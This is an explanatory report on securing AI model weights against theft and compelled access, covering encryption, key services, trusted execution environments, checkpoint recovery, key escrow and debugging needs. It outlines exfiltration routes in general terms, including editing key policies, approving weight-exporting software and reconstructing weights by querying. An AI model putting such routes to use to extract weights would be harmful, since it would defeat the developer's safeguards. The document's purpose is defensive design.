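# Disaster recovery, debugging and hardware migration as access paths to AI model weights

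## What would it mean for a developer to have no access to its own model weights?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Training starts with random values and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. To run the trained model, a computer puts each input through a long series of multiplications by those numbers. The largest models in 2025 had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anyone who has the weights in readable form can run or alter the model without the developer's help.

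Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND (2024), an American research institute, compared a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 with an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (short pieces of text). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and can also remove the model's safeguards. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which further training on a fairly small number of examples removed the safeguards and left the model's abilities intact.

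Most security work on model weights aims to stop thieves and employees working for them. A government might instead order the developer to hand the weights over. Such compelled access needs no break-in, because the people who carry out the order already have the permissions they need. A developer could truthfully say it cannot comply only if it had built a no-access design, meaning infrastructure that can run the model but from which no person or group under the developer's control can extract readable weights.

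Three ordinary needs each give a developer a reason to keep an access path, meaning any procedure, key or privilege by which someone could obtain readable weights. The developer must be able to restore a lost checkpoint, find out why a training run or a deployed model failed, and move weights to new machines when it replaces the old ones. Access paths include a spare recovery key, a debugging privilege, and break-glass access, which bypasses normal restrictions in an emergency.

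A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. It holds the weights at that moment and the optimiser state, a record of recent adjustments that the training program needs to resume from the same point. Anyone who can read a checkpoint can run the model as it then was, so checkpoints need the same protection as finished weights, but so far they have had less. In July 2026 Gekker and colleagues wrote that efforts to protect weights in use had focused mainly on running models rather than training them, even though training systems hold checkpoints that represent months of computing.

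### Encryption at rest and the chain of keys

The simplest protection is encryption at rest, in which the developer scrambles the file before storing it and only someone with the key can unscramble it. RAND sorted protective measures into five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. SL2 already includes 256-bit encryption of stored weights. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, so encryption reduces what the developer must guard from terabytes to 32 bytes.

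Developers usually add a further layer of protection called envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the weights, and a wrapping key encrypts the data key. The storage system holds the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key, and neither is usable without the wrapping key. One wrapping key can cover many data keys, so whoever controls it controls access to everything those data keys encrypt.

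The wrapping key, which encrypts the data key, can be stored in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. A machine that needs the weights sends the wrapped data key to a key management service, which has the HSM unwrap it and sends the data key back. Nobody at the company sees the wrapping key or can copy it onto a memory stick.

A developer that keeps its decryption key in a key service still falls well short of having no access to its weights. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, decrypting then requires authorisation under the key service's policy instead of knowledge of the key, and somebody has to write that policy. They give the example of an attacker who takes over an administrator's cloud account, finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, identifies the key that protects them, and edits the policy to grant decryption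 rights. An employee acting on a government order could do the same without having to steal an account.

### Why a developer cannot simply throw away the key

Messaging companies solve this problem with end-to-end encryption. The sender's device encrypts each message and the recipient's device decrypts it, so the company's servers relay only encrypted text. The company can discard its users' keys, or never hold them, and still run the service, because it can deliver messages without reading them.

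An AI developer's own machines have to read the weights, because the multiplications that produce an answer use their actual values. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for calculating on encrypted numbers, would remove that need in principle, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it was not yet mature enough for the scale and speed of AI models. Training on encrypted weights is harder still, since every step both reads and rewrites them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written with security staff from the leading developers, lists four activities that need direct access to weights: training, running the model, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and research into the model's inner workings. Even in its design, which is among the strictest published, the data is unencrypted inside the chip's compute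 cores while the chip works.

The two cases also differ in who bears the loss of a key. A developer that loses the only wrapping key loses its own model, while a messaging company keeps operating when a user loses a key and some messages with it.

A no-access design has to let machines, but not people, read the weights. Ordinary servers don't meet this requirement. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how weights are usually unencrypted in the host computer's memory and on the links between chips, where anyone with enough privilege over the machine can read them.

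### Trusted execution environments and attestation

The standard remedy is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's administrator cannot read. The hardware also disables debugging features such as breakpoints and traces inside the area, which helps keep its contents secret but makes it harder for engineers to find faults.

Attestation lets the key service distinguish a real TEE from an imitation. When the machine starts, the hardware computes hashes, or short digital fingerprints, of the software and firmware it has loaded. It puts these hashes in a report with a fresh public key, whose private half exists only inside the TEE, and signs the report with a key rooted in the hardware. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with its list of approved software. If both checks pass, it unwraps the data key, encrypts it with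 the fresh public key and sends it to the TEE through the host computer, which cannot decrypt it.

The loss of speed from running models under protection used to be a serious objection, but it mostly no longer is. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the overlap between cryptography and AI, reports a slowdown of under 7 per cent for a model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. The Blackwell benchmark, on newer chips, likewise reports that protected models run almost as fast as unprotected ones once engineers have corrected the software and settings.

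TEEs remain vulnerable to physical attack. The same survey describes a trend towards TEEs that sacrifice physical protection for speed, and Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. This may be tolerable for a cloud customer worried about a dishonest administrator. It matters more when the weights must be kept from a developer with its own data centre, because the developer's staff can physically tamper with the machines.

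The larger gap concerns who controls the list of approved software. Commercial TEEs chiefly protect a cloud customer from the cloud company. The model's owner keeps the company from reading the weights and decides which software may receive the key. A developer that holds this power over machines and software, called the enrolment authority, can approve a new program that only writes the weights to a disk, and the TEE will run it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic do raise the possibility of keeping the most dangerous models' weights from the owner as well, starting with the first stage of training. The developer could either train on hardened servers and destroy every unencrypted copy afterwards, or do all the training inside a TEE. Their paper does not cover the design of such a training system. Apple's Private Cloud Compute does try to restrict the operator itself, but it protects users' requests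 rather than weights.

### The test and four degrees of restriction

The test in each of the following cases is whether any group of people the developer commands could produce readable weights if an order arrived today.

The wording is deliberately broad. "Any set" includes the whole company acting together, so it is not enough to show that no employee could do it alone. "Produce" covers indirect methods as well as opening a file. RAND gives the example of a program that returns a single weight when given its position. The program looks harmless, but anyone who runs it enough times gets the whole model. "Today" limits the question to powers the developer already has, because whether a government could make it build new ones is a separate, partly legal question.

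Restrictions on access come in four degrees, and the test separates the upper two rows of the table from the lower two.

| Degree | Rule | Could the developer's own people produce readable weights? |
|---|---|---|
| No standing access | Nobody has permanent permission; each grant expires | Yes, one person with a fresh grant |
| No access by one person | A quorum, k of n authorised employees, must act together | Yes, any k of them |
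| No access by the company without an outsider's consent | The quorum must include someone the developer does not command | No, unless the outsider agrees |
| No extraction by anyone | No procedure outputs the weights at all | No |

*No standing access* is ordinary good practice. At SL3, RAND asks that permissions lapse unless renewed and that no more than 20 people be allowed to copy weights. Many companies probably lacked even these controls not long ago. In the May talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) informally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and mentioned that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops.

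*No access by one person* guards against a rogue employee. RAND wants several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call for two people to authorise sensitive operations on protected models or their keys, and suggest enforcing this by splitting the secret so that one person's part is useless alone. These measures are sound against bribery and theft but do little against an order to the company, since an employer can instruct five people as easily as one. Requiring more approvers raises the chance that somebody refuses or resigns, which may matter in practice, but the company could still comply.

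*No access by the company without an outsider's consent* changes the answer, because the developer no longer controls one of the required shares or signatures. The outsider must be able to block access but not gain it alone. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a cloud company hosting the key service could technically bypass the policies and decrypt the weights itself, so using such a company as the outsider would add an access path without removing any. An outsider who holds one of two required shares cannot read the weights alone, so the arrangement need not conflict with RAND's rule that third parties get no access to weights. How much protection it gives depends on who the outsider is, since a government that can order the developer to act may be able to order the outsider too. Published designs for weight security offer little guidance on choosing the outsider. Gekker and colleagues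 observe that who generates, holds and rotates the keys has significant policy implications, and that in TEE systems the hardware vendor manages the keys by default.

*No extraction by anyone* is the strictest degree, and nobody has yet achieved it for a frontier model. RAND's version, one of two storage options at SL5, is a device like an HSM that holds the weights as well as the keys. Its hardware would allow it only to run and fine-tune the model, so that no individual or group could get the weights out. RAND pairs SL5 with an "irrecoverable key policy", under which there is no alternative way to retrieve a key, so losing the key means losing the data. In 2024, RAND knew of no working example of such a device. Two years later, Gekker and colleagues estimated that their proposed version, the secure weight module, was still several years from production.

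RAND also allows that initial training may be impossible inside the device, in which case the developer would train on an isolated network and load the weights afterwards. Access to the model would then be less restricted during the months of training, and any surviving checkpoint would remain outside the device. The device also doesn't prevent imitation. Gekker and colleagues list as an open problem that someone with enough of a model's outputs can train another model to behave much like it. A developer under orders could supply those outputs in bulk.

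Even a perfect no-access design leaves open an order to run the model for the government.

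## What does restoring a lost checkpoint require?

Developers usually reload a checkpoint because a machine has failed in the middle of a training run. The storage and the keys are intact, so the software can load the latest checkpoint and restart within minutes. Far more rarely, a developer loses the storage, a whole data centre, or the keys that decrypt the checkpoints. Engineers call both cases recovery, but only the second gives a developer a reason to keep a spare key.

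### How often training runs fail

Large models train on thousands of chips. Each chip processes its share of the data, and the chips combine their results before any of them continues, so one failed chip can stop the whole run.

The best-known count of such failures comes from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics processing units (GPUs). Meta had planned 47 of them, for work such as firmware upgrades. The other 419 were unexpected, or one every 3.1 hours on average, and Meta attributed about 78 per cent of these to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

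Several newer reports cover other companies and larger clusters. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two runs by the company behind TikTok. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) covers a Google run on tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports on Meta's later work.

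| Run | Chips | Period | Interruptions | Productive time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 GPUs | 54 days | 419 unexpected, 47 planned | Over 90% |
| ByteDance, model with over 70 billion weights | 9,600 GPUs | Three months | 175, of which 20 were changes to code or data | Up to 97% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Several groups of 8,960 TPUs | Whole run | Several an hour from hardware | 93.4% |
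| Meta, recurring job | About 32,000 GPUs | Not given | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 95–97% |
| Meta, largest scale | About 100,000 GPUs | Estimate and test | One every 18 minutes | 44% with ordinary restarts, 80% with a new method |

The figures in the last column are only roughly comparable, because the companies measure productive time differently. Google's figure covers all the time its chips spent computing, including the roughly 4.5 per cent of steps that engineers repeated or rolled back while debugging.

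Individual servers seem to have become more reliable. Assuming eight GPUs per server, the Llama 3 run had about 3.8 unexpected interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, compared with 2.3 in Meta's later job. But clusters have grown faster than reliability has improved, and each stop idles more chips. At 100,000 GPUs, an ordinary restart took Meta up to ten minutes, which could leave only eight minutes of training before the next failure.

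Hardware still causes most unexpected interruptions. In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, faults in the GPUs' memory were the most common cause, at 22.9 per cent, followed by faults in devices attached to the server's main data bus, at 18 per cent. Software bugs caused 7.1 per cent. The list of causes doesn't include a lost data centre or a lost key, which is consistent with such disasters being rare but isn't enough to estimate their rate.

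### How a run restarts

Developers have reduced the time lost to each failure mainly by keeping spare machines and spare copies close to the run. ByteDance keeps enough health-checked standby machines to cover 99 per cent of the simultaneous failures it expects, which means four spares for a job on 1,024 machines. Google's system drops the failed group of chips and continues with the rest, so an interruption lasts tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more.

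Reading a checkpoint back from permanent storage is often too slow. In *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models, Google concluded that the usual periodic checkpoints in storage could not keep a training run that large productive. With a different approach, the productive share of its largest job rose from 85 to 97 per cent. Meta's new method divides the cluster into 10 to 20 replicas, each with a complete copy of the model. When one replica fails, the others keep training, and the failed one reloads its state from a working replica.

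*TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes which checkpoint copies survive each kind of failure. After a software crash, the copy in the same machine's memory survives. If the machine fails, a copy on a neighbouring machine survives. A power or cooling failure across a whole rack can destroy both, leaving only the copy in remote storage. The system therefore keeps frequent small updates in memory and sends complete checkpoints to remote storage less often.

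Fast recovery also puts copies of the weights in more places. In Meta's method, a healthy GPU writes its state to its server's ordinary memory, and the recovering GPU fetches it over the network. ByteDance stores backups in the memory and solid-state drives of other machines. Unless the developer encrypts these copies or keeps them inside a TEE, an administrator of any of those machines could read part of the model. Encrypting only the checkpoints in permanent storage would leave these copies exposed.

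### What a checkpoint contains

A checkpoint is several times larger than the finished model. Han and colleagues count 14 bytes for each weight. Two bytes hold the weight in the 16-bit form that the chips use for most calculations, four hold a more precise 32-bit copy, and eight hold two running averages that the optimiser uses to calculate the next adjustment.

A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model would thus take up about 14 terabytes (TB), including 2 TB of 16-bit weights. The exact ratio depends on the software. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a checkpoint of 12 bytes per parameter, because the software rebuilds the 16-bit weights from the 32-bit copy when it loads the file. For a model with 166.7 billion parameters, this comes to 1,863 gibibytes, or about 2 TB. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), the checkpoint for resuming training takes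 up 923 gigabytes (GB), and a separate file of 16-bit weights for running the model takes up about 225 GB.

The checkpoint's larger size does little to protect the weights. A thief, or an employee carrying out an order, needs only the weights, not the optimiser state. For the trillion-parameter model, that cuts the amount to copy from 14 TB to 2 TB. Leaving the 16-bit weights out of the checkpoint doesn't help either, since anyone with the checkpoint can round the 32-bit copy to 16 bits.

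Developers also keep older checkpoints. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of openly published models whose developers rolled the largest one back after sudden jumps in its error rate. They later started its next stage of training from the average of four checkpoints saved 1,500 steps apart. A backup plan therefore has to cover a series of checkpoints.

### How often to save one

Saving checkpoints more often takes more time but reduces the work that must be repeated after each failure. *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (Young, 1974) gives a formula for the best interval on the mainframe computers of the day. A short version of the derivation uses the time *s* to write a checkpoint, the interval *T* between checkpoints and the mean time *M* between failures.

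Writing takes up a fraction *s*/*T* of the run. A failure strikes on average halfway between two checkpoints and destroys *T*/2 of work, so repetition takes up a fraction *T*/(2*M*). The sum of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives

*T* = √(2 × *s* × *M*).

Young applied the formula to an IBM computer that took 15 seconds to save its work and failed about every 14.7 hours. The best interval between saves was 21 minutes.

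At the Llama 3 rate of one unexpected failure every 3.1 hours (11,160 seconds), and assuming a checkpoint takes 30 seconds to write, the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 30 × 11,160), or about 818 seconds (roughly 14 minutes). Writing checkpoints and repeating lost work each take up about 3.7 per cent of the run. Thirty seconds is ambitious for a 14 TB checkpoint, since the cluster would have to write about 470 GB every second. In *FlashNext-RL*, saving a much smaller checkpoint, together with the file for running the model, held up training for 102 seconds even after the engineers had sped it up. With that write time and the Llama 3 failure rate, the best interval would be about 25 minutes.

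The formula works less well on the largest clusters. *SPARe* (2026) explains that it assumes repeated work is the main loss, whereas at very large scale the restart itself can take longer. The paper gives an alternative that includes the restart time *r*: *T* = *s* + √(*s*² + 2*s*(*M* + *r*)). With a 30-second write, Meta's 18 minutes between failures and its ten-minute restart, the interval is just under six minutes, though the restart still takes ten minutes whatever interval is chosen.

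With Meta's new method, a failed replica reloads from neighbouring replicas, so the checkpoint in permanent storage is needed only when the whole system has to restart. The system writes that checkpoint only once every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes at 20 seconds a step.

### Why software has to release the keys

If the developer encrypts its checkpoints, a machine that loads one needs the data key. At the Llama 3 failure rate, a run has to load a checkpoint about eight times a day, at any hour. If a manager took 15 minutes to approve each release of the key, the run would lose nearly two hours a day, or about 32,000 GPU-hours on a cluster the size of Llama 3's. On Meta's largest cluster, the manager would get 80 requests a day, and the next failure would often come just after the previous approval. Someone who approves 80 nearly identical requests a day is also unlikely to examine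 each one.

The key service therefore has to release keys for routine restarts automatically, after checking the machine's attestation report. Standby machines could go through attestation while they wait and receive the key as soon as they join the run.

Some restarts need no new machine. If the TEE covers a whole virtual machine, it can outlast a crashed training program and still hold the key. *Leto* (2026) cites a ByteDance study of 19 large jobs in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training program resolved 73 per cent. These rates differ widely, so a developer would have to measure its own. By the ByteDance figure, most failures need some other remedy, often a replacement machine.

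Automatic release gives the key only to an approved machine, never to a person. It is compatible with the strictest no-access design as long as the approved software has no function for exporting the weights. Frequent hardware failure is therefore a weak reason to give staff access to the weights.

When the training program changes, however, somebody has to add the new version to the key service's approved list. ByteDance's engineers changed code or data 20 times during the three-month run and 31 times during a one-month run of another model. That would mean one or two approvals a week for the first run and one a day for the second, which is few enough for people to handle. But it also gives the developer regular opportunities to approve a program that copies the weights out.

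### When the storage, a site or the keys are lost

Disaster recovery depends on what the developer has lost. For example, a company might train in data centre A and copy every encrypted checkpoint, along with its wrapped data key, to data centre B, hundreds of kilometres away. The wrapping key might exist only in HSMs at A.

If the storage at A fails, the company fetches the latest checkpoint from B without anyone needing special permission, and the HSMs unwrap its data key as usual. On Meta's schedule, the run loses about half an hour of training, plus whatever B had not yet received.

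If a fire destroys the training machines but not the HSMs, the company can still recover the weights. It has to buy or rent new machines, and whoever holds the enrolment authority has to approve them to receive the keys.

A fire that destroys the HSMs is much worse. The checkpoints at B are undamaged, but no one can decrypt them. Any training machines still running with the weights in memory can save a new checkpoint under a new wrapping key, if their approved software allows it. Once those machines lose power, the company needs a backup of the old wrapping key. Without one, it loses the entire run, which would be about 21 million GPU-hours for a run like the 54 days of training that Meta reported.

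Sealing increases the dependence on hardware further by encrypting data so that only a particular chip, or a chip in a particular software state, can decrypt it. The secret needed for decryption never leaves the chip, so if the chip is destroyed, every copy of the sealed checkpoint becomes unreadable, wherever it is stored. A software update can also make the copies unreadable if the developer sealed them to the old version and did not reseal them first. Sealing can protect a working copy on one machine, but the developer needs another way to restore the model if that machine fails.

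A company can also lose its keys without a physical disaster, for example if an administrator deletes the wrong key or a faulty update locks everyone out.

### Four ways to keep a spare

A developer can prepare for the loss of its HSMs in at least four ways, and they leave very different powers in human hands.

| Backup | What would still lose the key | Path that people could use |
|---|---|---|
| Spare key in a safe | Loss or destruction of the spare | Yes: anyone who can open the safe |
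| Key split into *n* shares, of which any *k* suffice | Loss of more than *n* − *k* shares | Yes: any *k* holders together |
| Replicated HSMs | A fault or deletion that reaches every device | No direct path to the key, but administrators may be able to authorise its use |
| Second live site | Failure of both sites at once | No direct path to the key, but someone may be able to enrol a machine or program that exports the weights |

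Keeping a spare key in a safe is the cheapest option and the most dangerous. A 256-bit key fits on a sheet of paper, and anyone with that sheet and an encrypted checkpoint can decrypt the weights on any computer, without using an HSM, producing an attestation report or leaving a log entry. Rantos and Mitchell, in *Matching key recovery mechanisms to business requirements*, set the basic condition that breaking a system should take at least as much effort with a recovery scheme as without one. A readable spare fails that test unless the safe is as hard to break into as the HSM.

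Rantos and Mitchell distinguish two ways of organising recovery. In key escrow, a trusted agent stores a copy of the key or the information needed to rebuild it. In key encapsulation, the encrypted file carries an extra block from which an authorised agent can recover the key. A developer could use encapsulation for model weights by wrapping each data key twice, once under the everyday wrapping key and once under a recovery key. The agent then doesn't have to store a growing collection of data keys, but the recovery key can unlock every checkpoint that carries such a block.

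Splitting the key among several people means that no one person holds all of it. This is usually done with Shamir's secret sharing. To let any two people rebuild a key, the developer picks a line with a random slope that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at the key's value, and gives each person a different point on the line. Any two people can use their points to find the line, and therefore the key. One person alone can't narrow down the key, because lines through a single point cross the axis at every possible value. To require *k* people instead of two, the developer uses a curve that takes *k* points to determine. Real systems do the same arithmetic with whole numbers modulo a large prime.

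The company can have the holders rebuild the key only inside a new HSM, so that nobody can see it or photograph it on a screen. This doesn't remove the access path, because the people who set up the HSM also decide what it does with the key. A company under orders could assemble its quorum and configure the HSM to release the data keys.

But a split key can include an outsider. The developer could divide the key into two halves that are useless apart, then share one half among five employees so that any three can rebuild it, and the other among three outside organisations so that any two can. Neither the company nor the outsiders could rebuild the whole key alone, but it could still be rebuilt if one outsider were lost. This matters because, as Rantos and Mitchell warn, an outside agent might go bankrupt, relax its security or be bought by a competitor.

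Disaster recovery can tolerate the delay this involves. Rantos and Mitchell note that a company recovering archived data can usually accept a slower response than the police, who may want keys within an hour or two. A developer that has just lost a data centre will need days or weeks to rebuild, so waiting a day for outsiders makes little difference. If training required the same wait eight times a day, it would stop altogether.

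With replicated HSMs, people don't handle the wrapping key. The devices send it to one another in encrypted form, and each site has a working copy. If each of three sites had a 1 per cent chance of losing its HSM in a given year, and the losses were independent, the chance of losing all three that year would be one in a million. Real losses are less independent, because the devices may run the same firmware and have the same administrators, and a command to delete a key may reach all of them within seconds.

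People still set the policy on who may have a data key unwrapped, and they still decide which new devices join the group. A developer could fix the policy and the membership when it creates the key, then destroy the ability to change either. That would close this access path, but the developer could never replace a failed device, and it would eventually lose the model when the last of the three HSMs failed.

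A company can apply the same idea to whole machines, not just keys, by running a second live site. Protected machines at site B hold the keys and a current copy of the model. If site A burns down and the company rebuilds it, the machines at B check the new machines' attestation reports before sending them the keys. Meta's replicas already recover in a similar way, though only within one run and without the same protection for the keys.

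Frontier developers have some of the necessary equipment, since Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several data centres and Meta places its replicas in different buildings. But Meta's buildings are close together, so a flood or a regional power cut might disable all of them. Each site would also need a hardware security module (HSM) or a sealed copy of its keys to restart after losing power.

With replicated HSMs or a second site, a developer can survive the loss of a site without anyone holding a readable key, such as a spare in a safe. Whether people can still reach the weights then depends on who may change the policy, admit a device or approve new software.

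### What security guidance asks for

Keeping backups is ordinary security advice. RAND's controls for model weights include "Regularly back up model weights and store them in secure locations," both to protect against theft and to allow recovery after a compromise. Backups clearly help with recovery. They do less against theft because each copy is one more thing to steal, so their safety depends on the encryption that RAND recommends separately. The backup advice also covers only the weights and not the keys, which RAND wants to be unrecoverable by anyone at its highest security level.

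US government rules go further. FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, draws its requirements from a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). FedRAMP's *Contingency Planning (CP)* page assigns these requirements to three classes, with the most in class D. All three must back up their systems, protect the backups and be able to restore the system to a known state. Classes C and D must also encrypt backups and keep a separate storage site with equivalent protection. Class D must also test its backups by restoring a sample.

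These rules don't specify who should hold spare keys. But a provider can't restore an encrypted backup without the key, so the key has to survive whatever destroyed the original. The NIST catalogue also describes a redundant second system at another location, much like the second live site, although none of the three classes requires it.

FedRAMP notes that the distance between two sites matters less against a hostile cyberattack than against other threats. The same is true of a legal order compelling the company to give access, because the company can direct its staff at both sites.

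Control SC-12(1) in the NIST catalogue requires an organisation to keep information available despite "the loss of cryptographic keys by users". The accompanying discussion describes key escrow as "a common practice" for doing this and gives a forgotten passphrase as an example of a lost key. STIG Viewer's *SC-12 Cryptographic Key Establishment and Management* page, which has an older version of the text, marks the control as High, and FedRAMP requires it for High systems.

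A developer might cite this control as a reason to keep an escrowed key, but it requires only that the information remain available and does not specify a method. It also refers to keys lost by users, which was long the typical problem. Rantos and Mitchell cite a company that in 1995 received about 18 calls a day from businesses locked out of their own data. In roughly a third of the cases, disgruntled former employees had refused to hand over their keys. In another third, people had died or left without passing on their keys, and in the rest, current employees had lost them.

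On a narrow reading, SC-12(1) doesn't apply to a wrapping key that an HSM generates and never reveals, because no user has the key to forget or leave with. An assessor might read the control more broadly and ask what happens if the HSM fails. The developer could then point to replicated HSMs or a second live site, either of which keeps the information available without giving a person a copy of the key.

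## What must engineers see when a training run or a deployed model fails?

Reloading a checkpoint restarts a training run but doesn't show why it stopped. If the cause was a faulty chip or a bug in the code, the run may fail again, or continue and produce a worse model. Engineers traditionally find the cause by logging in to the machine and examining its memory, which contains the weights when the machine is running a model.

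Most investigations need much less than that. Engineers use four main kinds of evidence, which reveal very different amounts of the model. Some of this evidence consists of tensors, the arrays of numbers that a model calculates with. The weights are tensors, and so are the activations, which are the intermediate results for a particular input.

| Evidence | What the engineer receives | Does it expose weights? |
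|---|---|---|
| Summary metrics | A few numbers per step, such as the average error | Hardly at all |
| Selected tensors | Some of the arrays inside the model | Yes if they hold weights, and often indirectly if they don't |
| Full memory dump | A copy of everything in memory at the moment of a crash | Yes, and possibly the keys too |
| Interactive session | Live control of the machine, with the freedom to run new commands | Yes, whatever the engineer chooses to read |

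A run that logs 1,000 four-byte numbers at each of 100,000 steps produces 400 megabytes of metrics, which is 0.02 per cent of the size of a trillion-parameter model's 16-bit weights (2 TB). A memory dump from one 80 GB chip could hold 4 per cent of the weights, so dumps from 25 chips could hold them all. An interactive session has no such limit on how much data it can expose, which is why Apple removed remote shells from Private Cloud Compute and the draft SL5 standard bans interactive coding.

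### Jumps in training loss and numerical errors

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts its training data. It should fall gradually, but sometimes it jumps. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) lists the model's design, training settings and data quality among the usual causes, and adds faulty hardware as one that researchers have studied less. An engineer can't identify the cause from the loss alone.

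The gradient norm and the largest attention logit are also useful summary metrics. At every step, the training program calculates a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss, and the gradient norm measures its overall size. The largest attention logit is the highest score the model computes for how much one piece of text matters to another. Engineers can use a sudden rise in either metric to tell when the trouble began and sometimes which part of the model it began in.

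The engineer can then reload a checkpoint from before the jump and repeat the same steps. If the jump returns, the data or the settings are the more likely cause, and the engineer can test whether it's the data by leaving out the suspect part. If it doesn't, a passing hardware fault is more likely, provided the software does its calculations in exactly the same order each time. Someone may have to read the training data for this, but not the weights.

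Numerical errors arise because chips store each number in a fixed number of bits. A result that is too large becomes infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN ("not a number"), which spreads through every later calculation that uses it. Counting the infinite and NaN values in each layer of the model usually locates the problem and reveals almost nothing about the weights.

Some numerical errors are easier to miss. Most training programs clip the gradient, multiplying it by *τ*/*G* if its norm *G* exceeds a limit *τ*. In the experiments by Altenbernd and colleagues, a fault sometimes made *G* infinite, so the multiplier became zero. The program then discarded that step's gradient, and the optimiser kept adjusting the weights using only its record of earlier steps. The norm would be infinite if measured before clipping but a harmless-looking zero if measured afterwards, so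 a developer that relies on metrics has to choose them carefully.

### Chips that calculate wrongly

A chip with a hidden defect can return a wrong answer without reporting an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Google estimated that it happened every week or two during Gemini's training, and Meta blamed it for six interruptions in its 54-day Llama 3 run. Error-correcting memory protects stored numbers but not the arithmetic, so it doesn't prevent these errors.

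Altenbernd and colleagues imitated such faults by flipping single bits during matrix multiplications while training small models on one GPU. The 16-bit numbers in their models use one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. Flipping a digit bit had no noticeable effect, but flipping an exponent bit can multiply a number by 2³² (about 4 billion) or more.

The effects depended on where the fault occurred. Faults in the gradient calculation could raise the gradient norm from its usual 2 or so to between 100 and 10¹⁹. Faults in the calculation of the model's predictions mostly did little lasting harm, although in one operation they pushed the largest attention logit into the thousands or far beyond. Many faults left the final loss almost unchanged, but the weights in every faulty run differed from those in a fault-free run, and only a direct comparison of the weights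 showed this.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with real defects. A cloud company gave the researchers 15 servers that had failed its tests. They trained the same model on each faulty server and on a healthy one, using a compiler that fixed the order of every instruction, so any difference had to come from the fault. After each block of the model, they compared the two servers' results and overwrote the faulty server's with the healthy one's to stop errors from building up.

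On the worst server, about 3 per cent of the numbers the attention blocks produced were wrong. On three others, the error rate was below one in a billion, and three more made no errors in this test. Errors tended to come in bursts. When the researchers let the errors accumulate, the loss in pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) stayed close to normal while the weights drifted from the correct ones. During fine-tuning, the loss jumped on some servers, and in some cases the faults ruined the model.

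An engineer who watches only the loss can therefore miss a faulty chip. Finding it may require comparing full tensors, including the weights, but a machine can do this. This study mainly measured mismatch frequency, the share of numbers that differed between the two servers. Two TEEs could calculate that figure together and release only the result.

### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

Deployed models fail too, often because of the software that runs them. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three bugs in its infrastructure (McAllister, 2025, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*).

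The earliest bug was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent 0.8 per cent of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change in how the company spread its traffic made the error worse on 29 August. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Engineers need only a log of which server handled each request to find a fault like this.

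On 25 August, a wrong setting on Anthropic's TPU servers caused another bug. The model occasionally gave a high probability to text that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers. The bug was visible in the answers themselves, and Anthropic later added an automatic test for unexpected characters.

The remaining bug was in a compiler, the program that translates a model's code into instructions for a particular chip. To choose the next token, Claude's software picks from the candidates with the highest probabilities. The software calculated those probabilities in 16-bit precision, but the compiler converted some of the operations to 32-bit, which the TPU's processors handle natively. The operations then gave different results for which candidate was most probable, and the software sometimes dropped the most probable one.

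Anthropic's engineers had added a workaround for a related symptom in December 2024. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the top candidates, which returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes and model configurations. The symptoms also changed depending on which operations ran before and after, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution. It eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

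Engineers did not need to read Claude's weights to recognise this fault. An automatic check could compare the approximate list of candidates with the exact one and report any difference. Anthropic also published code examples that illustrate the bug, so engineers outside the company could study it without the model.

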